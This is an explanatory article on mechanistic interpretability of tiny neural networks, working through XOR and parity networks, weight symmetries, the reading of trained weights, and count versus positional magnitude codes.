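# Reading learned strategies from the weights of small evolved and trained neural networks

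## Small networks, the XOR task, and what counts as a strategy

An artificial neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers through many small calculations of the same kind, called neurons. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs are good enough, so the rule the network follows is implicit in those numbers and nobody writes it down. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover such rules. It has succeeded only in part for large networks. In a network with a handful of neurons, a person can follow every calculation with pencil and paper, and the rule they find is often not one an engineer would have chosen.

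### Neurons and activation functions

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and adds one more number, the bias. The total is the neuron's pre-activation, z:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through a neuron with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, a bias of 0.5, and inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. Its pre-activation is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.87. The neuron then applies an activation function to this number to produce its output. Four activation functions matter for what follows.

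| Activation function | Rule | z = −0.87 | z = 0.87 | z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1 if z is above 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Tanh | (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ) / (eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) | −0.70 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| ReLU (rectified linear unit) | z if z is above 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.87 | 2 |

A neuron with the threshold function is called a threshold unit, or a perceptron in older literature. Its output depends only on whether the pre-activation is above zero. A ReLU passes a positive pre-activation on unchanged, while the sigmoid and tanh squeeze the pre-activation into a fixed range. A threshold unit takes less work to read than a ReLU because an analyst needs only the sign of its sum to know its output, whereas a ReLU's output also depends on the exact value of the sum if it is positive.

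Some authors let a threshold unit output 1 when its total input is exactly zero. Some use a threshold instead of a bias, so a threshold of 1.5 is equivalent to a bias of −1.5.

### The XOR task

XOR (exclusive or) returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It is the standard test for small networks because a single threshold unit cannot compute it. One threshold unit can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions of two binary inputs, all except XOR and its complement (Bland, 1998, *Learning XOR*).

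The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that a threshold unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b did compute XOR. Each row of the truth table then imposes a condition on the pre-activation:

| x₁ | x₂ | XOR | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | b ≤ 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + b > 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + b > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since w₁ + w₂ + b is zero or less, b must be positive, which contradicts the top row's condition that b is zero or less.

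The contradiction requires all four rows of XOR, as the computer scientist Humphrys notes. A single unit can get three rows right, but not all four. In the notation used here, Humphrys's counterexample sets both weights to −4 and the bias to 5, which gives pre-activations of 5, 1, 1 and −3. These satisfy every row but the top one.

*The XOR Problem*, a chapter of an online textbook, adds a geometric proof. The four inputs are the corners of a square, with the two that should give 0 at the ends of one diagonal and the two that should give 1 at the ends of the other. Because the pre-activation is a plain weighted sum, its value at the centre of the square is the average of its values at the ends of either diagonal. That value would have to be zero or less according to the first diagonal and positive according to the second, which is impossible.

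To compute XOR, a network needs a layer of hidden neurons between its inputs and output, and two hidden neurons are enough. XOR is therefore about the smallest task that requires a network to have internal structure worth studying.

### Two ways to find the weights

A genetic algorithm works on a population of networks. Suppose it starts with 100, all with random weights. It runs each one on the task and scores it. For XOR, the score could be the number of rows of the truth table the network gets right. The algorithm keeps the best 20 and builds 80 new networks from them by recombination, which takes some weights from one parent and some from another, and by mutation, which changes a weight at random. The cycle repeats until a network scores well enough. Midler and Vazquez (2026) describe a simpler variant, in which the next generation consists of the best performers with random noise added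 to their weights.

Gradient descent works on one network. It calculates, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight moved slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. For a weight leading into an output neuron, Bland gives the step as

change = learning rate × input × slope of the activation function × (target − output)

With a sigmoid, the earlier neuron from Jurafsky and Martin outputs 0.70, which is 0.30 below a target of 1. The slope of the sigmoid at that point is 0.21. At a learning rate of 0.5, the weight of 0.3, whose input is 0.6, rises by about 0.02. A training run consists of thousands of such steps. Hidden neurons have no target of their own, so backpropagation sends the output error backwards through the connections and gives each hidden neuron a share of it.

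Gradient descent cannot train threshold units because that formula uses the slope. A threshold function is flat everywhere except at its jump, so the calculated step is always zero, and gradient descent needs a function such as the sigmoid instead. A genetic algorithm uses only the final score. It can therefore handle threshold units and weights restricted to a few allowed values, as *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, a textbook chapter on evolving networks, points out.

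Neither procedure specifies how to do the task. The score or error depends only on the network's answers, so any weights that give good answers will do. The same chapter describes an evolved network that balances two poles of different lengths on a moving cart, without direct readings of how fast the poles are falling. An engineer would probably begin by estimating the speed of each pole. The evolved network has a single hidden neuron, connected back to itself, which tracks how the difference between the two poles' angles is changing. This is enough to tell whether the poles are falling towards each other or apart.

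Gradient descent produces similar surprises. Casey Primozic (2023), in *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition*, trained a network with 422 parameters (weights and biases) to add two 8-bit numbers. The trained weights looked more like a digital-to-analogue converter, which turns bits into a voltage, than the logic gates Primozic had expected. Those gates would have passed carries along, as in a processor's adder circuit.

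### What counts as a strategy

From here on, a strategy is the rule by which a network turns inputs into outputs, stated so that it predicts the network's internal values as well as its outputs. Two hand-built XOR networks show why predicting the internal values is the more important part of this definition.

One solution to XOR, called the counting network here, comes from *Breaking Through*, a later chapter of the textbook that contains *The XOR Problem*. Both of its hidden threshold units add the two inputs. One has a bias of −0.5 and comes on when at least one input is on; the other has a bias of −1.5 and comes on only when both are. The output unit subtracts the second from the first, with a bias of −0.5. The other solution, called the case network here, uses one hidden unit to detect each of the two positive cases. One hidden unit computes x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, the other computes x₂ − x₁ −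 0.5, and the output unit comes on if either hidden unit is on.

| Inputs | Hidden outputs, counting network | Hidden outputs, case network | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The two networks give the same answer on every row of the table. Internally, the counting network doesn't preserve which input was on. The case network does, but it loses the difference between "neither" and "both". Their outputs can differ on inputs outside the table. For example, given 0.5 and 0.5, the counting network outputs 1 and the case network outputs 0.

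Two networks can be wired differently and still use the same strategy. *Breaking Through* gives another XOR network, built from an OR unit, a NAND unit (which is off only when both inputs are on) and an AND unit. Its NAND unit is the counting network's "both" unit with 0 and 1 swapped, and the output unit's pre-activation is the same in the two networks on all four inputs.

Bland enumerated the combinations of functions that the three threshold units can compute. Each unit can compute 14 functions, which makes 14³ = 2,744 combinations, and 16 of those compute XOR. These 16 fall into two families of eight, one containing the counting network and the other the case network. Combinations in the same family differ only in the order of the hidden units or in swaps of 0 and 1 at the hidden units.

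Units that compute the same gate can still have different pre-activations. A unit with weights 1 and 1 and a bias of −0.5 computes OR, and so does one with weights 3 and 1 and the same bias, but only the first has a pre-activation that depends only on how many inputs are active. Thresholding removes this difference from the output, whereas a ReLU would pass it on to later units, which is one reason to state strategies in terms of pre-activations.

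It matters most for networks that use a magnitude code, in which the size of one number, rather than which neuron is active, distinguishes input cases. In Primozic's network, the weights roughly double from one binary digit to the next, so a single pre-activation can track the sum of the two numbers.

### Three claims an analyst might make

Claims about a network's outputs, its parts and its rule are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence. An analyst can check "this network computes XOR" by running the network on its inputs. To check "only these two hidden neurons matter", the analyst has to remove some parts and run it again. "The hidden neurons check whether at least one input is on and whether both are" is a claim about the rule, so it has to predict the numbers inside the network.

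The LessWrong post *Investigating basin volume with XOR networks* shows that a network's neurons need not correspond one-to-one with the parts of its rule. Its experiments used gradient descent to train XOR networks with three hidden neurons, one more than the task requires. In about 70% of 20 runs, one hidden neuron could be removed without changing any classifications. In at least one of the other runs, two hidden neurons computed the same logic function, and each supplied half of the weight going into the output. Deleting either one broke the network, but doubling the outgoing weight of the other repaired it. The trained network therefore needed both neurons, even though they served a single function in its rule.

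Claims about rules are also harder to establish than they look. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR and listed every circuit in it, meaning every sub-network that links inputs to output. When they ran each circuit on its own, 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they found an average of about 536 ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates consistent with the neurons' actual outputs.

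So many readings qualified partly because the criteria were loose. An interpretation counted if it sorted each neuron's outputs into 0s and 1s, with any choice of cutoff. A circuit counted if it still gave the right answers after the rest of the network was removed, even if its internal sums no longer matched those of the intact network. Requiring a reading to predict the pre-activations of the intact network should eliminate many of these candidates, though two people could still disagree by describing the same numbers at different levels of detail.

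### Why small networks are useful

A network with n binary inputs has 2ⁿ possible input patterns. XOR has four, and a network with two hidden neurons and one output has three pre-activations for each, so a proposed strategy gives 12 numerical predictions, all of which an analyst can check. Sixteen binary inputs give 65,536 patterns, which a computer can still check quickly. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10²³⁶ possible patterns, and at that size or above, a check can cover only a sample. Even a complete check of the binary patterns doesn't cover other inputs, as the disagreement at 0.5 and 0.5 shows, so a claim about a network that takes continuous inputs has to specify which inputs it covers.

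Small networks also make sense as a starting point because they should be easier to understand completely. If researchers still can't fully explain a network with a few hundred parameters, they are a long way from fully explaining one with billions. *AlgZoo*, from the AI safety research organisation ARC, is a collection of small trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, meant as a test for anyone who hopes to understand networks completely. According to *AlgZoo*, researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding enormous ones.

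### Modules

Many people hope that some networks can be divided into modules, which are groups of neurons with strong connections to one another and weak connections to the rest of the network. Engineers build systems from modules, and bodies have separate organs such as the heart and liver, so looking for modules in a trained network is natural.

Modular networks appeal to analysts partly because they leave fewer cases to check. Suppose a network with eight binary inputs must report whether the left four and the right four each contain a certain kind of pattern. Analyzed as a whole, it has 256 cases. If a separate module handles each half and sends a single 0 or 1 to a small final stage, there are 16 cases for each module and 4 for the final stage, 36 in all, and the analyst can study each part separately. Changing the task from "both halves" to "either half" would alter only the final stage.

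All of this assumes that boundaries in the wiring match boundaries in the task, but they may not. Structural modularity is a property of the connections, and researchers usually measure it with a graph score, Q. Functional modularity is the degree to which different parts of the network do different parts of the task. A tightly wired group of neurons may do several unrelated things at once. Two strong connections between groups may cancel each other exactly, so the wiring diagram shows a link where no information passes.

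## Reading an XOR network step by step

An XOR network with two hidden neurons has nine parameters: four weights into the hidden neurons, two weights out of them, and three biases. Reading the network's strategy from these parameters takes six steps.

1. List every input the network can receive. XOR has four.
2. Run the network on each input and write down every pre-activation and every output, including those of the hidden neurons.
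3. Rewrite the weights in a standard form, so that arbitrary differences in order, scale and sign disappear.
4. For each hidden neuron, note which inputs it separates from which.
5. State the rule that leads from these separations to the answer.
6. Build a new network by hand from the rule alone, and compare its table with the one from step 2.

The table comes before any interpretation of the weights because it shows what each neuron does on the inputs that actually occur. Step 6 catches misnamed neurons, including one in a reading of trained XOR networks discussed below.

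### Changes that leave the function intact

Two networks can compute the same function with different weights, so a difference in raw weights does not always mean a difference in behavior. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the weight changes that leave a network's function the same, and three of them matter for small networks.

The simplest way to rearrange the weights without changing the network's output is to swap two hidden neurons, moving each one's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight together. The output neuron then adds the same contributions in a different order. This works with any activation function.

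A ReLU neuron also allows rescaling. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive number c multiplies its output by c, and dividing its outgoing weight by c cancels the effect. *Copula Representations and Error Surface Projections for the Exclusive Or Problem* (2019) gives weights from ReLU networks trained on XOR, among them a neuron with two weights of 1.1426 and a bias of −1.1426. Suppose that its outgoing weight is −1.75:

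| | Incoming weights | Bias | Output at 1, 1 | Outgoing weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before rescaling | 1.1426, 1.1426 | −1.1426 | 1.1426 | −1.75 | −2.00 |
| After rescaling | 1, 1 | −1 | 1 | −2.00 | −2.00 |

Both versions output 0 on the other three inputs. The awkward decimals made the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) hard to recognize. This neuron appears again below.

Rescaling fails for sigmoid and tanh neurons, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes. For example, doubling a pre-activation of 0.87 raises the output of tanh from 0.70 to only 0.94. But tanh has a different symmetry. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), an analyst can flip the signs of a tanh neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight together without changing the network's output.

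Sigmoid and threshold units allow a similar flip, with a correction. Reversing the signs of the incoming weights and bias changes the unit's output from h to 1 − h. To compensate, the analyst reverses the sign of the outgoing weight and adds the weight's old value to the next neuron's bias. In the OR–NAND network from *Breaking Through*, the NAND unit has weights of −1 and −1, a bias of 1.5 and an outgoing weight of 1, and the output unit has a bias of −1.5. Flipping the NAND unit produces the same weights as the counting network. The hidden unit now has weights of 1 and 1, a bias of −1.5 and an outgoing weight of −1, and the output bias is −1.5 + 1 = −0.5.

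The two hidden units can go in either order, and each can be flipped or left as it is, so every such network has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. This is why each of Bland's two families has eight members.

A standard form picks one version from each set. Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, sets three requirements for it: networks that differ only by these changes should get the same form, the form should be as close to unique as possible, and a definite algorithm should produce it. For XOR networks, a short recipe will do:

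- For a ReLU neuron, divide the incoming weights and bias by the size of the largest incoming weight, and multiply the outgoing weight by the same number.
- For a threshold unit, do the same division but leave the outgoing weight alone, since only the sign of the pre-activation affects the output.
- Flip tanh, sigmoid and threshold units where necessary, so that the first incoming weight is positive.
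- Sort the hidden neurons by how many of the inputs turn them on.

Sorting by the weights themselves would be simpler, but a tiny change in a weight could then reorder the neurons. Kutomanov compares neurons by the inputs that activate them for this reason. (In a recurrent network, whose neurons feed back into one another, rescaling has to correct the feedback weights too.)

A standard form doesn't remove every meaningless difference. According to Zhao and colleagues, under certain conditions, reordering neurons and flipping signs are the only changes that preserve a tanh network's function. ReLU networks can have other function-preserving changes. For example, a neuron with weight 0 and bias 0 always outputs 0, and so does one with weight 0 and bias −1, but no rescaling turns one into the other. An analyst should therefore also delete neurons that never activate and merge duplicates.

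### Four networks that compute XOR

In the tables below, s is x₁ + x₂, the number of inputs that are on. Each arrow leads from a neuron's pre-activation to its output.

The counting network from the previous section computes OR minus AND with threshold units. Its hidden pre-activations are s − 0.5 and s − 1.5.

| Inputs | "At least one" unit | "Both" unit | Output pre-activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
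| 0, 0 | −0.5 → 0 | −1.5 → 0 | 0 − 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 → 1 | −0.5 → 0 | 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 → 1 | −0.5 → 0 | 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1.5 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 |

The first hidden unit separates the case where no inputs are on from the rest, and the second separates the case where both are on from the rest. The network outputs 1 if the number of inputs that are on has reached one but not two.

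The difference network uses two ReLU neurons and computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Its output neuron has no activation function, so it outputs the weighted sum itself.

| Inputs | x₁ − x₂ | x₂ − x₁ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 0, 1 | −1 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 → 1 | −1 → 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Each neuron outputs how far one input exceeds the other, and at most one is on at a time. Their sum is the distance between the inputs, |x₁ − x₂|. This network is the ReLU counterpart of the case network, which also has one hidden unit for each positive case.

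The ReLU count network computes s − 2·ReLU(s − 1). It is the worked example in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning*. In the chapter's version, a second ReLU neuron with weights of 1 and 1 and no bias computes s.

| Inputs | s | s − 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 → 0 | −1 → 0 | 0 − 2 × 0 = 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 1 − 2 × 0 = 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 1 − 2 × 0 = 1 |
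| 1, 1 | 2 → 2 | 1 → 1 | 2 − 2 × 1 = 0 |

As the count s goes from 0 to 1 to 2, the output has to rise and then fall, which no single weighted sum can do. The neuron ReLU(s − 1) stays at zero until s passes 1. From there, its weight of −2 more than cancels the further rise in s, so the output falls. The other hidden neuron never receives a negative pre-activation on these inputs, so it outputs s unchanged, and direct connections from the inputs to the output could replace it.

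The last network, here called the shortcut network, connects both inputs directly to the output unit. It also has one hidden threshold unit, with pre-activation s − 1.5, which connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) built this network by hand in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*.

| Inputs | Hidden unit | Output pre-activation | Output |
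|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −1.5 → 0 | 0 − 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | −0.5 → 0 | 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | −0.5 → 0 | 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.5 → 1 | 2 − 2 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 |

Here the rule is to come on when any input is on, unless both are.

The final column is 0, 1, 1, 0 in all four tables. Three of the networks use only the sum of the inputs, while the difference network uses only their difference. Reordering, rescaling and flipping can't turn weights of 1 and 1 into weights of 1 and −1, so this distinction remains in the standard form. It also affects the answers for inputs outside the table. The difference network and the ReLU count network disagree when both inputs are 0.5, as do the case and counting networks.

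### Reading a trained network

Hand-built networks have convenient weights, and trained ones usually don't. Rumelhart and colleagues also trained a network with the shortcut design, using sigmoid neurons. In the solution they published, both inputs have weights of −6.4 to the hidden neuron, whose bias is 2.2. The output neuron has a bias of 6.3, weights of −4.2 from each input and a weight of −9.4 from the hidden neuron. Steps 1 and 2 give this table:

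| Inputs | Hidden pre-activation | Hidden output | Output pre-activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 2.2 | 0.90 | −2.2 | 0.10 |
| 0, 1 | −4.2 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| 1, 0 | −4.2 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| 1, 1 | −10.6 | 0.00 | −2.1 | 0.11 |

The outputs are close to 0.1 and 0.9. Rumelhart and colleagues typically used these values as training targets because a sigmoid reaches 0 and 1 only with infinitely large weights.

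The hidden neuron comes on only when both inputs are off. The output neuron is on by default because of its large positive bias. The hidden neuron turns the output off when neither input is on, and the two direct connections together turn it off when both are on. Rumelhart and colleagues read the network the same way and call it a sort of mirror image of their hand-built solution.

A change of variable shows how exact the mirror image is. Let t be the number of inputs that are *off*, so that s = 2 − t. The hidden pre-activation, 2.2 − 6.4s, becomes 6.4t − 10.6. With h for the hidden neuron's output, the output pre-activation, 6.3 − 4.2s − 9.4h, becomes 4.2t − 2.1 − 9.4h. Dividing the first by 6.4 and the second by 4.2 makes them easy to compare with the hand-built network:

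| | Hidden neuron | Output neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | s − 1.5 | s − 0.5 − 2h |
| Trained | t − 1.66 | t − 0.5 − 2.24h |

The division would change a sigmoid neuron's outputs but not the sign of each pre-activation, and the signs are enough for this comparison. The gap between 2 and 2.24 arises because the trained hidden neuron reaches only 0.90 when it is on, and 2.24 × 0.90 is about 2.0.

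So the trained network counts zeros where the hand-built one counts ones. For step 6, an analyst can build the shortcut network, feed it 1 − x₁ and 1 − x₂, and check that each neuron is on for exactly the same values of x₁ and x₂ as its trained counterpart.

### What training finds

Rumelhart and colleagues trained XOR networks hundreds of times, some with the shortcut design and some with two hidden neurons and no direct connections. Only two runs failed, both with two hidden neurons. Both runs ended in the same state, in which the second input turned on both hidden neurons, whose contributions to the output cancelled. The output was therefore stuck at 0.5 for two of the four input patterns, and further training only made the weights larger.

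A recent replication, *XOR*, had more failures. With two hidden neurons, 5 of its 30 runs stalled, and the successful ones took a median of 730 epochs, or passes through the four inputs. The replication compares this with about 558 sweeps in the original, but that figure comes from the single shortcut network analysed above. It is more fairly compared with the replication's own shortcut networks, where 29 of 30 runs succeeded, with a median of 1,005 epochs. For two hidden neurons, the 1986 chapter gives an average of about 245 presentations of each pattern, from experiments by a student, Yves Chauvin, that used a lower learning rate and a different stopping rule. The replication was slower in both cases, though a single run and a differently measured average are weak benchmarks.

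The replication attributes its extra failures to a step it left out, which was to perturb the weights of a stalled run and continue. A failure rate for XOR also means little without the range of starting weights. Bland cites experiments by Hirose and colleagues in which every run failed when that range was ±0.05, none failed at ±0.5 or ±1, and half failed at ±5. Bland also disputes that failed runs are caught in local minima, arguing that the error surface has exactly 16 minima, all of them solutions. On that view, a stalled run is on a nearly flat part of the surface, from which a way down still exists.

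The basin-volume experiments on LessWrong, mentioned earlier, started with two hidden neurons rather than three. Those networks kept getting only three of the four rows right, even after the experimenters tuned the training settings. Adding a third hidden neuron produced a perfect score on the first run, although the trained network, like most of the later ones, still worked with one hidden neuron removed. The experimenters guessed that the extra neuron had helped training get around ridges in the error surface. Rumelhart and colleagues similarly report that they often found more elegant solutions by giving a network more hidden units than it needed and noticing that some went unused.

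The LessWrong experimenters then trained the two-neuron version 100 times and grouped the resulting weights. They interpreted the networks that reached 75% accuracy as three NOR gates, two in the hidden layer and one at the output. The accuracy supports this interpretation, because the NOR of two identical NORs is OR, which differs from XOR only when both inputs are on and so gets three of the four cases right.

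They read the networks with 100% accuracy as a NAND gate, a NOR gate and an implication gate. "A implies B" is false only when A is true and B is false, and rebuilding the network from these gates gives the wrong answers:

| Inputs | NAND | NOR | NAND implies NOR | NAND and not NOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

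The implication gate produces the complement of XOR. Reversing its direction makes the output always 1, and no other arrangement of the three gates works. If the hidden neurons are NAND and NOR, the output neuron has to compute "NAND and not NOR", which is the negation of the implication. The experimenters probably misnamed the gate, since the networks classified all four inputs correctly.

With that correction, these networks belong to the same family as the counting network, with both hidden units flipped. The replication describes its own networks similarly, with one hidden neuron close to OR, the other close to AND, and an output that subtracts the AND neuron from the OR neuron. The trained shortcut network also relies on a count. However, *Copula Representations and Error Surface Projections for the Exclusive Or Problem* reports a ReLU neuron that uses the difference rule, with weights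 of 1.22 and −1.22 and no bias, as well as the sum-type neuron rescaled earlier. In that paper, most of the successful ReLU networks converged to a function called F∞, and F₀ was the second most common result. In the usual notation for such functions, these would be the ReLU count rule and the difference rule respectively. Gradient descent on XOR seems to produce counting more often, but an analyst can't assume it for any particular network.

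### Common mistakes

It is a mistake to read a unit's weights without its bias. A threshold unit with weights of 1 and 1 is always on with a bias of 0.5, computes OR with −0.5, computes AND with −1.5, and is never on with −2.5. The signs of the weights can also mislead. Every connection in the trained shortcut network has a negative weight, yet switching on one input raises the output from 0.10 to 0.88. The input turns off the hidden neuron that was suppressing the output neuron, whose bias then raises its activation.

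Another easy mistake is to read a sigmoid neuron as on or off when it isn't saturated. A neuron is saturated when its pre-activation is far enough from zero for its output to be close to 0 or 1. Bland gives the OR–NAND network sigmoid neurons without changing its weights, and its outputs become 0.42, 0.44, 0.44 and 0.42, far from the 0, 1, 1 and 0 of XOR. Multiplying all the weights and biases by 100 saturates every neuron, which restores almost perfect answers.

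Another of Bland's networks, by contrast, computes XOR only because one neuron is *not* saturated. Its hidden pre-activations are 7 − 5s and −0.5 − 5s, and its output neuron has weights of 13 and −37 and a bias of −6.

| Inputs | First hidden neuron | Second hidden neuron | Output | Output with threshold units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 7 → 1.00 | −0.5 → 0.38 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 2 → 0.88 | −5.5 → 0.004 | 0.995 | 1 |
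| 1, 0 | 2 → 0.88 | −5.5 → 0.004 | 0.995 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | −3 → 0.05 | −10.5 → 0.00 | 0.005 | 0 |

The second hidden neuron's pre-activation is negative for every input, so an analyst who looked only at signs would call the neuron permanently off and conclude that the network computes NAND. But when both inputs are off, the neuron outputs 0.38. Multiplied by its weight of −37, this subtracts about 14 from the output neuron's sum, which switches the network's output from on to off, as XOR requires. In Bland's search of many sigmoid networks that solve XOR, reading the neurons as threshold units gave either one of the 16 valid combinations of gates or one that differed from a valid combination in a single hidden unit. The error is usually small, but it can change the function the network appears to compute.

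A third mistake is to name a neuron after a logic gate that it matches only on some inputs. In the counting network, the "both" unit is never on without the "at least one" unit, so the output unit receives only three combinations from "at least one" and "both", in that order: 0 and 0, 1 and 0, and 1 and 1. Its outputs for these are 0, 1 and 0, the same as an XOR gate's. But it would also output 0 for the fourth combination, 0 and 1, where XOR gives 1, because a single threshold unit can't compute XOR.

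The same error is easy to make with the neuron ReLU(s − 1), which outputs 0, 0, 0 and 1 on the four inputs, just as AND does. With a third input of the same weight, however, it would output 2 when all three were on. "The amount by which the count exceeds one" is a better name than AND because it describes both when the neuron is on and how large its output is.

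## Recognising strategies that store information in size

With three inputs, the output of the neuron ReLU(s − 1) is a simple magnitude code, because its size gives later neurons more information than whether the neuron is on. Such codes are easy to miss, because an analyst who records only which neurons are active discards the output sizes.

### Counting with equal weights

A count code gives every input the same weight, so the sum is proportional to the number of inputs that are on. The counting solution to XOR is the smallest useful example. Parity extends XOR to more inputs, and the answer is 1 when an odd number of them are on. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on parity problems with two to eight inputs, and the networks generally learned to count the inputs that were on.

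In the idealised four-input version, each of the four hidden neurons has a weight of 1 from every input, and their biases are −0.5, −1.5, −2.5 and −3.5. If three inputs are on, three hidden neurons come on. The output weights alternate between 1 and −1, so the hidden neurons' contributions cancel in pairs, leaving 1 if an odd number of inputs are on and 0 if an even number are.

One trained network reached its solution after 2,825 presentations of each of the 16 patterns. Its hidden neurons behaved as follows:

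| Inputs on | Hidden neurons 1 to 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Neuron 2 is on only when the count is 0, neuron 4 when it is at most 1, neuron 1 when it is at most 2, and neuron 3 when it is at most 3. These are four thresholds on a single number. The network counts the inputs that are off, as the trained shortcut network for XOR does.

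Several neurons with the same input weights but different biases are a strong sign that the network uses a count code or compares some other sum with several thresholds. The hidden neurons in the replication *XOR* have this pattern too, with thresholds at different values of x₁ + x₂.

A count is easy to compute, but a network of threshold units needs several neurons to use it. The network needs another threshold each time the correct answer changes as the count rises, which happens four times for four-input parity.

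The count also discards which inputs were on, which helps when the task doesn't depend on that information. *On Algebraic Constructions of Neural Networks with Small Weights* (Kilic, Sima and Bruck, 2022) illustrates this with three-input parity. With weights of 1, 2 and 4, the patterns with an odd number of inputs on have sums of 1, 2, 4 and 7, so a circuit has to check for four values. If every weight is 1, it only has to check for 1 and 3.

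### Weights that double

When the task does depend on which inputs are on, a network can use a positional code. Weights of 1, 2 and 4 turn three binary inputs into a number from 0 to 7:

| Inputs with weights 4, 2, 1 | Sum |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 4 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 5 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 6 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 7 |

Weights 1, 2, 4, …, 2ⁿ⁻¹ give n on/off inputs 2ⁿ different sums, one for each pattern. Each weight is larger than all the smaller ones put together, so anyone who knows the sum can work out the inputs one at a time, starting with the largest weight. With weights 1, 2 and 4, for example, a sum of 6 is at least 4, so the input with weight 4 must be on. That leaves 2, so the input with weight 2 is also on and the input with weight 1 is off.

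The cost is precision. Every extra input doubles the range of the sums, while neighbouring sums stay 1 apart. The hardest patterns to separate are the one in which only the largest weight is active and the one in which all the others are, which with three inputs means 4 against 3. Suppose that each weight may be wrong by up to a fraction e of its size. In the worst case, the two sums stay in order only if

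4(1 − e) > 3(1 + e)

so e must be less than 1/7. For n inputs the limit is 1/(2ⁿ − 1). A count code is much more forgiving. With eight inputs, its hardest comparison is between four inputs and three different ones, which is again 4 against 3.

| Inputs | Levels, count code | Largest safe error in weights | Levels, positional code | Largest safe error in weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 33% | 8 | 14% |
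| 4 | 5 | 33% | 16 | 6.7% |
| 8 | 9 | 14% | 256 | 0.39% |
| 16 | 17 | 6.7% | 65,536 | 0.0015% |

An analyst shouldn't insist on exact doubling, because the weights 3, 5, 6 and 7 also give 16 different sums, and their largest weight is 7 rather than 8. Even in the best sets that Kilic and colleagues knew of, though, the largest weight still doubled with each added input. It was about 0.22 × 2ⁿ for n inputs, compared with 0.5 × 2ⁿ for powers of two.

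Distinct sums establish a positional code only if something later in the network treats them differently, because almost any unequal weights produce distinct sums. The OR unit with weights of 3 and 1, mentioned earlier, has four different pre-activations, but its threshold separates only the lowest from the rest.

### When only a few weight values are allowed

Some experiments restrict weights to a short list of values, which can rule out a positional code. If the allowed weights are the whole numbers from −2 to 2, a neuron with two inputs can still use weights of 1 and 2. With three inputs, the highest and lowest sums can differ by at most 6, so the eight patterns have at most seven possible sums and at least two patterns must share one. Negative weights don't help, because changing a weight's sign only shifts all the sums by the same amount and changes which patterns produce them.

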